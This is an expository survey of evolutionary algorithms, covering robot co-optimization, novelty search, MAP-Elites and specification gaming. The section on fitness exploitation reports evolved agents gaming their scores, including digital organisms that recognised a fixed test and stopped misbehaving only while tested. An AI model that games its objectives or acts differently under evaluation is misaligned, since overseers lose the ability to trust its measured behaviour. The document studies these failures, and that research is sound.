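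Shrinking the mutation steps more slowly guarantees that the search will escape a local peak, but it then takes very long to settle on any peak. Rudolph prefers to add one offspring per generation, mutated using a fixed, wide distribution. This requires one more evaluation per generation, and how much it helps in practice was still unknown.

### Robots whose bodies stop evolving

In the examples so far, a gene is good or bad mostly by itself. Premature convergence is harder to avoid when a gene's usefulness depends on other genes, and those genes have already adapted to its rival. Robots with evolving bodies are the best-studied case. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. Nobody clearly surpassed their complexity for two decades, despite far faster computers.

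In *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016) measured when the body and the controller of an evolved robot each stop improving. Their robots were soft blocks of up to 7 × 7 × 7 cubes (voxels). Some voxels were passive tissue, and others were muscles that swelled and shrank rhythmically. One part of the genome determined the body, and the other set the timing of each muscle and the rhythm all the muscles shared. Fitness was the distance travelled.

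In some experiments, Cheney and colleagues froze the body after a certain number of generations and let only the controller keep evolving. Robots with bodies frozen at generation 25 did not end up significantly worse than robots whose bodies could change for all 5,000 generations. With 30 runs and a p-value of 0.06 at the closest point, a small difference may still exist. Controllers needed between 100 and 250 generations to reach the same stage. On average, the final body appeared at generation 558 and the best controller at generation 2,926.

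*Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) uses a thought experiment to explain why a new body may start at an unfair disadvantage. A four-legged robot has a controller that swings each leg with just enough force to take a step. A mutation lengthens the legs, which ought to make the robot faster. But the controller still applies the same force, so the heavier legs don't swing far enough and the robot stumbles. An ordinary algorithm discards it at once. A change to the controller has no such side effect, because the body still carries out each command as before.

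One tested remedy protects robots with new bodies from early elimination. Each robot has a "morphological age", the number of generations since its body last mutated. One robot can eliminate another only if it travels farther and its body is no older. A robot with a new body is therefore safe from older champions, and can eliminate them once it travels farther than they do. Nobody has to decide in advance how long the protection should last.

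The experiment used smaller robots of up to 125 voxels, with 25 parents and 25 mutants in each generation. Half the mutations changed the body and half the controller, and there was no crossover. Each version ran 30 times for 5,000 generations. In the published article, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2018) report these averages:

| Version | Distance (voxels) | Times a new body started behind its parent and overtook it |
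|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| New controllers protected | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| New bodies protected | 32.0 | 76.7 |

The middle row makes the result convincing because it suggests that the gain in distance did not come from variety in general. Protecting new controllers, like any kind of protection, weakens selection and keeps the population more varied, but it barely helped. In preliminary trials, changing the proportion of body mutations, from 1% up to 99%, had not solved the problem either.

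After generation 1,000, robots with protected bodies improved from 25.9 to 32.0 voxels, while those without protection improved only from 21.0 to 21.7. The experiments were simulated and used one kind of soft robot with very simple controllers. Cheney and colleagues expected robots with rigid limbs and a central controller to need more readjustment after a change of body.

In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) later checked what evolutionary searches miss. They trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 workable bodies of flat robots that fit into a 3 × 3 grid, which gave an estimate of how good every body can be. They then ran two evolutionary algorithms 100 times each on bodies and controllers together, for 10,000 generations. The first, which compares robots by age as well as score, found a near-optimal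 body in only 7 runs. The second, MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method that reserves places for different kinds of body, found one in only 13.

Many runs ended on a body that wasn't even a local peak. In 73 runs of the first algorithm and 35 of the second, changing a single voxel would have led to a better body. Yet the bodies themselves were easy to search. When Mertan and Cheney scored each body by its known potential, a population half the size consistently found near-optimal bodies in a tenth of the generations. The algorithms failed because they scored new bodies with controllers made for old ones, and so kept eliminating bodies with more potential than the survivors. Early in training, the ranking of the best bodies did not correlate with their final ranking. Bodies picked more or less at random therefore received more controller training and became hard to displace, which Mertan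 and Cheney compare to a first-mover advantage in business.

Other researchers make a new robot's first test fairer by letting it learn beforehand. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* describes an infant learning stage during which a new robot can neither reproduce nor be removed, whereas under Cheney and colleagues' scheme it can already reproduce. A learning stage gives a better estimate of what a body can do, but it also uses computation on bodies that will never perform well. Another approach is to use controllers that still work when the body changes. Mertan and Cheney (2023), in *Modular Controllers Facilitate the Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Soft Robots*, found that modular controllers cope better with body mutations, so more of those mutations succeed. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) describes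 training one universal controller in advance, after which even crossover between two bodies works.

An inherited reward function should have the same problem. Its fitness depends on the behaviour an agent learns from it, so a promising new set of reward weights may score poorly if the agent has had little time to learn or starts with habits that suited the old weights.

### Ways to keep a population varied

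Protecting new bodies works because it targets a known cause. Most methods for preserving variety are more general.

Fitness sharing makes similar members split their score. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between members *i* and *j*, for example the number of bits in which they differ, the shared fitness of *i* is

*f*ᵢ′ = *f*ᵢ / Σⱼ sh(*d*ᵢⱼ), where sh(*d*) = 1 − *d*/σ if *d* < σ, and 0 otherwise

The sum includes *i* itself, at distance 0. Ten identical robots that each score 100 get 10 apiece, so a lone robot of a different kind with a score of 30 has three times their fitness. Its kind spreads until there are three of them for every ten of the others, when all have the same shared fitness. The method requires comparing every pair of members (190 pairs for a population of 20, almost half a million for 1,000), and the designer has to guess the radius σ. Some of the population also stays permanently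 on inferior solutions. The distance also has to reflect differences in behaviour, since two of Axelrod's players could differ in thirty genes that never came into use and play identically.

In crowding, an offspring competes for a place with the member most like it, often its own parent. This requires no similarity radius and prevents a good newcomer from wiping out a group of very different members. It also slows the newcomer's spread, so crowding takes longer on easy problems but is less likely to stop improving too early on hard ones.

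Island models divide the population into groups that breed separately and occasionally exchange members. Drift is faster on each island. Four islands of five members lose 20% of their internal variety per generation, against 5% for one population of 20. Different islands may settle on different solutions, however, and a migrant can bring in a gene that its new home has lost. The designer has to set the rate of migration, since frequent exchanges turn the islands back into one population and rare ones leave each of them stuck. (A later section describes a test of three islands against one.)

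Age layers protect newcomers from established members by having each member compete only with others whose ancestry goes back about equally far. The youngest layer regularly receives random new members, and much of the computing time goes to newcomers that produce no lasting improvement. A random newcomer is also no better at generation 5,000 than at generation 1, whereas a protected robot with a mutated body inherits most of its parent's design. In one of Cheney and colleagues' runs, the average distance travelled by robots with newly mutated bodies rose from 18.7 to 22.9 voxels during evolution.

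The crudest method is to start from scratch. This throws away all progress, but the number of runs needed is easy to calculate. If each run has a 7% chance of success, as with the first of Mertan and Cheney's algorithms, 42 independent runs give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance is 13%, 22 runs are enough.

None of these methods reliably prevents premature convergence. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), which evolves prompts for language models, tried random parent selection, newly introduced members, partial restarts and fitness sharing on a task with the small model GPT-2, and found them inadequate against the problem. Greater diversity also does not always lead to better results. In *Beyond Speedups* (2026), larger populations improved the final scores of all four algorithms tested on a mathematical function with 200 variables, but the algorithm that stayed most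 diverse, differential evolution, made little progress late in its 100 iterations. In Mertan and Cheney's experiment, MAP-Elites reached 65 local peaks, compared with 27 for the other method, but did not produce significantly better robots.

### Telling convergence from success

A single run can't show whether a population has found the best solution or is stuck. In both cases, the members resemble each other, most mutations make them worse, and the best score has stopped rising.

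Independent runs give better evidence, because if they end with different solutions and unequal scores, most of them stopped too early. In Axelrod's 40 runs, only the 11 that did exceptionally well revealed that the other populations had not reached the best available strategy. Cheney and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 paper that earlier work with soft robots, including some of their own, interpreted such differences as creative variety. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) found, as expected, that separate runs with fixed controllers arrived at similar bodies that moved in nearly the same way, while runs with evolving controllers ended with a wider range of bodies and worse performance.

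Separate runs may arrive at similar designs because they share a bias, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the design is good. Without protection, many of Cheney and colleagues' robots ended up as nearly full, legless cubes. These shapes were often present in the random starting populations, and major changes to the body had usually stopped by generation 50. With protection, several of the best runs started from different bodies and reached the same two-legged body only after hundreds or thousands of generations. A shared bias in the first generation is a much less likely explanation for this later agreement.

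A designer can also test the final solution by changing one part at a time and letting the rest readjust before scoring it again. This would have exposed many of the failures in Mertan and Cheney's runs, where changing a single voxel would have led to a better robot body. The test works only if a better solution is a small change away. When the fitness function is deceptive, meaning that higher scores lead away from the best solution, every run may get stuck at the same inferior solution, and every small change to it may make it worse.

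## Maze robots selected for novelty instead of progress

If robots in a maze are scored by how close they get to the exit, one in a dead end beside the exit can score better than one on the right route, which may first lead away from the exit. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) evolved simulated robots in two mazes with such dead ends. They compared rewarding robots for closeness to the exit with ignoring the exit and rewarding them for finishing somewhere new. A longer article, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), added tests of when rewarding novelty works.

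### Why getting closer leads into a dead end

Each robot has 400 time steps to get from the start to the goal. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors show the direction of the goal. A neural network maps these readings to two outputs, one for turning and one for moving forward or back. The genome describes the network, so the robots inherit a policy and learn nothing during their lives.

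The ordinary fitness function is

*f* = 300 − *d*

where *d* is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out. A robot that finishes within five units of the goal has solved the maze. On the medium map, dead ends lead close to the goal, and a robot has to weave some way along a harder route before it scores better than it would in a dead end. On the hard map, the route to the goal passes through areas with much lower scores.

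Suppose the goal is at (50, 100), a dead end is at (50, 80), and the only way round passes through (20, 40). A robot that stops in the dead end is 20 units from the goal and scores 280. A robot that reaches (20, 40) has covered part of the route, but it is 67 units from the goal and scores only 233. Selection favours the robot in the dead end, so the fitness function is deceptive. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull and loosens only when you push your fingers further in.

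On the hard map, some robots start on the right route, but selection removes them. Extra variety or a fresh start produces more of these robots without raising their scores, so one of them still has to get most of the way by luck. Premature convergence is a different problem, in which the population has lost a useful variant that would spread if it appeared again.

### NEAT

Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen describe in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. NEAT evolves both a network's wiring and its connection weights, whereas many earlier methods fixed the wiring and evolved only the weights. It starts with small networks that have no nodes between inputs and outputs, and mutations then add nodes and connections. In the maze experiments, an offspring had a 0.5% chance of gaining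 a node and a 10% chance of gaining a connection.

Two networks with different wiring are hard to cross, because the tenth connection in one may not correspond to the tenth in the other. NEAT therefore gives each new piece of structure a number when it first appears, and crossover lines up pieces with the same number. NEAT also groups similar networks into species, which reduces competition between different structures. This gives a network with a new node time to adjust its weights, much as the protected robots in the previous section had time to adjust to a new body.

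Species also keep the population varied, and NEAT uses a form of fitness sharing. NEAT therefore already had safeguards against premature convergence when it ran on the hard map.

### Scoring novelty

Novelty search leaves the algorithm unchanged but replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. This requires a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that sums up what an agent did. In the maze, it consists of the two coordinates of the robot's final position. The novelty of a robot *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours:

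ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *k*

where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest behaviour. The comparison includes the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. Without an archive, the population could drift back to places it had already explored.

Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15, but this example uses 3. Three earlier robots finished in the dead end, at (50, 84), (53, 80) and (53, 84). A new robot that stops at (50, 80) is 4, 3 and 5 units from them, so its novelty, the mean of those distances, is 4. One that stops at (20, 40) is about 53, 52 and 55 units away, so its novelty is about 53. The robot in the dead end scored higher on closeness, 280 to 233, but scores lower on novelty.

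The advantage disappears once three other robots have finished 3, 4 and 5 units from (20, 40). A robot that stops at (20, 40) then also scores only 4, and the next reward goes to a robot that finishes somewhere else. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only so that it can end the search when one does.

### Results on both maps

Lehman and Stanley did 40 runs of each version on each map, with a population of 250 and up to 250,000 evaluations per run. As a control, they gave robots random scores.

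| Robots selected for | Medium map: runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard map: runs solved | Average evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not reported |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 | not reported |

Selecting for closeness helped on the medium map, though it took three times as long as selecting for novelty. On the hard map, it did no better than random scores. At a success rate of 3 in 40, it would need about 13 runs on average to succeed once, or more than three million evaluations.

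Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium map had 25 connections on average, compared with 67 when robots were selected for closeness to the goal. Its success does not depend on NEAT. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different algorithm, which started from random wiring and did nothing to preserve genetic variety. Selecting for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, while selecting for both novelty and fitness found more exact ones.

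A simulated two-legged robot provided a harder test. Its fitness was the distance it travelled in 15 seconds, so a long fall forwards could score higher than a clumsy first attempt at stepping. Its novelty was judged by the position of its centre of mass, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs, the robots selected for novelty travelled 4.0 metres on average, and the best travelled 13.7 metres. Those selected for distance averaged 2.9 metres, and the best travelled 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

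### Does this mean abandoning objectives?

The maze results support a narrower claim than the advice that ends Lehman and Stanley's first paper: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." The experimenters chose the robot's final position as the descriptor, and the task was to reach a position. A search that collects final positions will reach the goal if it collects enough of them. Selection ignored the goal's location, but the descriptor still contained a good deal of information about what kind of goal it was.

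*Abandoning Objectives* includes several tests of how much the descriptor matters. In one, the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, which is also the ordinary fitness measure, and novelty search solved the hard map in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor treats all robots at the same distance as identical, even if one is on the right route and another is stuck in a dead end on the other side of the goal. If the search reaches the dead end first, it doesn't reward a later robot for reaching the same distance on the right route.

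Changes that kept distant places distinct did much less harm. Recording the robot's position 200 times during its trip, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Lehman and Stanley also divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. The search was slowest with a grid of 16 squares, where a solution took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number. Selection for closeness, however, usually found no solution.

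Novelty search failed most seriously when the researchers removed two outer walls of the hard map. A robot could then leave the maze and finish anywhere in the empty space around it. Each new spot counted as novel, and reaching it required no skill at avoiding walls. Novelty search solved this map in 5 of 100 runs, down from 39 of 40 with the walls in place. Selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different. Much of novelty search's earlier success had depended on the outer walls, because they left robots few ways to be novel except by getting further through the maze.

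Novelty search also creates no pressure to refine a solution once it has found one. *Abandoning Objectives* suggests refining promising results with an ordinary fitness function, and warns against concluding that novelty is simply "better". *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) suggests that points with low evolvability, which it calls "dissimila", also hinder novelty search, much as local peaks hinder a search for fitness.

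Later researchers tried to make the method depend less on a hand-picked descriptor. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016), learned descriptors outperformed both hand-coded and generic ones in simulated mazes. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2023), Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues used no descriptor. They trained a network to predict what the agent would observe after each action, and scored policies higher for reaching situations where the prediction was wrong. As the network learns about a place, the reward for going there shrinks. On maze and robot-control tasks, this method outperformed established methods that rely on descriptors. The designer still decides what the network observes and how much weight to give prediction errors.

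### MAP-Elites: keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards a bad way of walking as much as a good one if both are new. Quality-diversity methods search for variants that are both different from one another and good of their kind. The best-known one is MAP-Elites, which *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used to prepare a six-legged robot for damage.

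The robot's controller has 36 parameters that set the timing and size of its leg movements, and its performance is the distance it walks in five seconds. The descriptor has six numbers, one for the share of time that each leg touches the ground. Cully and colleagues rounded each number to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. Each combination is a cell in a large table that has room for one controller per cell. The algorithm fills this table, or map, as follows:

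1. Generate 400 random controllers and simulate each one, recording how far the robot walks and how much it uses each leg.
2. Put each controller in the cell that matches its use of the legs. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one that walks farther.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its controller, and give each parameter of the copy a 5% chance of changing.
4. Simulate the copy and find its cell, which may differ from its parent's. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the controller already there. Otherwise discard it.
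5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, in this case until the program has tested 40 million controllers.

A slow gait that hardly uses the left middle leg can therefore survive alongside a fast gait that uses all six, because the two never compete. Each filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, so a single good controller can't take over the population.

Mouret and Clune examined MAP-Elites more closely in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which they called a preliminary draft. In one test, networks had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, even when only the best network counted. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found long paths through many regions of the map. Mediocre networks of one kind, which a search for the best network alone might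 have discarded, had evolved into good networks of another kind.

### A robot that learns to limp

Each map for the six-legged robot took about two weeks to compute and contained around 13,000 gaits. All the simulations used an undamaged robot, so the map could not show directly which gaits would work once the robot was damaged. Cully and colleagues used it as a first guess and corrected it by trial and error.

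The robot starts with the gait that has the highest predicted speed. If the result is disappointing, it lowers its predictions for similar gaits too. After one test, ignoring a small allowance for measurement error, the new prediction for a gait *x* is

new(*x*) = map(*x*) + *s* × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where *s* is the similarity between *x* and the tested gait, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the injured robot manages only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a predicted speed of 0.36 drops to 0.21. A very different gait predicted to reach 0.32 stays at 0.32 and becomes the more promising choice. (The robot also slightly favours gaits about which it is uncertain.) It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

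Cully and colleagues tried this on the physical robot and compared it with a standard hand-designed gait, which reached 0.24 metres per second on an intact robot. The median speeds were:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
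| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute, without any diagnosis of what was broken.

Most of this success came from the map. In simulations with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second within 17 trials. Picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21, because nearly all of them were competent ways to walk. The same kind of trial-and-error search, run directly on the 36 parameters without a map, reached only 0.04.

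The method fails if the map contains nothing suitable. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage, using the position of its gripper as the descriptor. The arm always reached its target in 12 cases, but in the other two it succeeded only 60% and 80% of the time, because the movements it needed lay outside the map. For the walking robot, though, the exact descriptor mattered little, and even six measurements picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

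The walking tests were also simple, since the robot only had to go forward. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let damaged robots recover while travelling between targets among obstacles, without being returned to the start after each trial. The robots regained most of their ability to move.

*MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) points out that MAP-Elites is slow when a policy has many parameters, because its mutations are random. Comparisons within a cell can also be unfair. In Mertan and Cheney's experiment with evolving bodies, MAP-Elites eliminated promising bodies whose controllers had not yet adapted to them.

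### Prompts, opponents and rewards

Recent work applies quality diversity to agents whose genomes are not lists of motor settings. In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026), the archive holds prompt templates that tell an agent how to plan. The search builds the archive in advance, and the agent follows one template at a time during a task. If its plan runs into trouble, it can switch to a template that leads to different behaviour, much as the injured robot switched gaits. (Later sections cover archives of coding agents and of rules written in English.)

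Competition makes it harder to decide which variant is the best of its kind, because a score depends on the opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) compares ways of choosing opponents for evolving pursuers and evaders. Pursuers won about 47% of their contests when opponents were chosen by rank, 41% when they were chosen at random, and 37% when they were chosen by behaviour. However, random choice produced the most varied pursuers, which covered 59% of the possible range of behaviours, compared with 50% to 56% for the two rank-based versions. Choosing opponents by rank thus seems to have reduced variety somewhat, although the uncertainty ranges for coverage overlap.

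*Habitats* (2026) evolves the agents' objectives. Each agent trains on its own reward function, and the system then scores every policy under every reward function. With 20 agents, this produces a table of 400 scores. Quality is the agents' average score under their own reward functions, adjusted so that larger reward values alone don't raise it. Diversity is how much the agents' rows of scores differ.

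This measure of diversity compares what the policies achieve, not the reward functions. Suppose one forager inherits a reward for eating red berries and another inherits a reward for exploring. If both learn to walk the same loop past the same bushes, the difference in their values adds nothing to the measured diversity.

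## Simulated creatures that exploited their fitness functions

In fitness exploitation, the search finds behaviour that scores very highly but isn't what the designer wanted. This differs from the failures in which the search falls short of the best score, as happens with premature convergence. It also happened in the hard maze, where selection for closeness to the exit rarely produced a robot that reached it and earned the highest possible score. Some of the best-known examples of fitness exploitation are the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s.

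### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Sims's creatures consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints. The genome was a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node gave the dimensions of a block and the type of joint that attached it to the rest of the body. An arrow could lead back to the node it started from, and several arrows could lead to the same node, so a single description of a leg segment could produce a long limb or a row of legs. Each node also contained a smaller graph for the control circuit, so every copy of a leg had its own controller. The circuit had sensors, simple processing units and outputs that set the force at the joint.

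In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) selected simulated creatures for tasks such as swimming or moving over land. A typical population had 300 creatures, a fifth of which survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

On land, a creature's score was its average horizontal speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, that the early creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, instead of pushing with limbs or wriggling as Sims had hoped. Some somersaulted, which carried them further.

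When a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre of mass moves about 5 metres sideways. Over the ten seconds, that averages 0.5 metres per second without any use of muscles, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A mutation that lengthens a block therefore raises the score immediately, whereas a new leg is useful only with a controller that moves it at the right time.

To prevent this, Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature had sunk as low as it could, before scoring it. Later creatures shuffled, hopped and crawled like inchworms. In another experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and Sims started taller ones further away so that they couldn't win by toppling onto it.

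### Wrong scores, faulty simulators and valid surprises

The falling creatures obeyed the simulated physics. The mistake was in the score, which rewarded speed from any source. Peter Krcah, who bred similar creatures to jump, made this kind of mistake twice. His first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity was already high.

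Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. Watching them showed that, instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have prevented this, since the head was near the ground when the foot was up.

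Programs can also exploit errors in the simulator, even when the scoring is reasonable. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. The programs were producing a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter after 99,999. The simulator then recorded no stress, although the real force would have been enormous.

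Cheney and colleagues found a subtler error in an early experiment with soft robots that moved across the ground. Their simulator advanced time in small steps and, to save computation, used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. When the simulator pushed the cells back out, it added energy that the robots had not generated, which made them vibrate and drift at a good speed.

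In other cases only the researchers' expectations are wrong. The map of gaits for the six-legged robot in the previous section had a cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. Cully and colleagues assumed that it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. In the video, the simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. It did cover the distance, and the score measured only that. This gait could be useful to a robot with six damaged feet, but not if the robot carries a camera on its back.

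These categories overlap. In one experiment, a digital organism had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. It could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected it to take one step too many. Instead, it counted its steps and stopped at the end. Lehman and colleagues count this solution as valid. A fixed count would presumably fail on a longer trail, so whether the solution is good depends on whether the trail's length was supposed to be part of the task.

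Whether an exploit counts as a flaw in the score or in the environment can also depend on how researchers fix it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were meant to learn to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents left the area in which they had control, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, it would have counted as a flaw in the score.

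### Why selection finds the gaps

Anyone asked to design a fast walker knows that a falling tower doesn't count. Selection depends only on the fitness function, which contains none of this background knowledge unless the designer writes it in.

Evolution also tests many variants. In Sims's populations, about 240 new creatures appeared each generation, or 24,000 in 100 generations. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the score, there would be a 91% chance that at least one did. Selection would then multiply that variant, and later mutations would refine it. Real offspring aren't independent, because they resemble their parents, but this makes some gaps easier to find, since each small gain in height, for example, can build on the last.

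Unintended solutions can also far outnumber the expected one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, to see whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers smoothly. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Smooth steering requires a delicate balance between the connections to the two wheels, while a very large range of settings produces spinning. The spinning robots also coped better with high speeds and small differences in hardware.

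None of these agents had to aim at a high score. Sims's towers inherited a shape and a controller, and no gene referred to speed. Nor is the problem peculiar to evolution. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has also produced bodies that score by falling, and a humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet almost always in the air. (The next section returns to this problem in language models.)

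The usual remedies for premature convergence don't help here. A larger population or more restarts will test more variants, so they may find a gap sooner. Premature convergence shows up as a population that stops improving, whereas Feldt's programs and Krcah's second set of jumpers attracted attention because their scores were too good.

### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. A single well-documented case proves that fitness exploitation happens, and the 32 together give a good idea of the forms it takes. The collection can't show how often it happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researchers wanted.

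The selection of anecdotes could make exploits seem more or less common than they are. Researchers are more likely to remember and submit a funny failure than an uneventful success. But Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that researchers often fix a bad fitness function before the final experiment and never report it. Exploits that nobody notices don't become anecdotes either. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. Their long experience makes this plausible, but the anecdotes alone don't establish it, and they themselves propose a survey of researchers. The 2026 collection adds 26 cases from a wider range of methods, but these are also a selection.

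A few original papers report counts. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train networks to play Atari games, scoring each network by the points it earned. In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms and should advance to the next level after completing one. In one of the three main training runs, the network found a previously unknown bug. After a certain sequence of moves, the game stayed on the first level, the platforms blinked and the player collected close to a million points.

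Even the network from that run triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games. The networks from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 games, too low for either to have triggered it even once. Three runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a search can miss an exploitable flaw.

### Repairs that open other gaps

According to Lehman, experimenters usually respond by patching the fitness function, then evolution produces a different exploit and the cycle repeats. A patch removes one group of high scorers, and selection then favours whatever scores best among the rest. For example, Krcah's second fitness function excluded motionless towers but not creatures that swung a pole into the air.

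Evolving organisms can adapt to a test meant to catch unwanted variants. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and can run faster by performing certain computations. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication so that he could study another effect, so the system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

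The isolated test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment. Ofria responded by giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the rise in replication rates but did not stop it, because organisms now performed the useful computations only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking replication rates along each line of descent, removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

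A common remedy for errors in a simulator is to add noise. The roboticist Nick Jakobi proposed hiding badly modelled effects in an "envelope of noise", according to *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013). If the simulated friction varies from trial to trial, a gait that works only at one exact value gets a poor average score. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), researchers added noise to the sensors, motors and environment. The evolved controllers generally worked on real robots but lost some performance. For example, robots that held their position by moving in small circles made larger circles on real water.

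Too much noise can create a gap of its own, because it may produce solutions that rely on the noise, according to *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007). It is also hard to know what kind of noise to add for legged robots. *Crossing the Reality Gap* therefore recommends estimating how well the simulator matches reality for each solution, so that the search can avoid behaviour it simulates badly. This may exclude some good solutions, since the best ones often exploit peculiarities of their environment, as *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) points out.

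Evolving robots on physical hardware removes the simulator, and *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) presents this as a complete way around the mismatch between simulation and reality. But using hardware doesn't correct a flawed fitness function, and evolution can also exploit anything in the laboratory that raises the score.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They left out capacitors, the parts that normally set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. They scored each circuit on whether it produced a signal, how closely the signal matched a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and how steady that frequency was. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Its wiring was acting as an antenna and picking up radio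 waves from nearby computers, and the circuit generated no oscillation of its own. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

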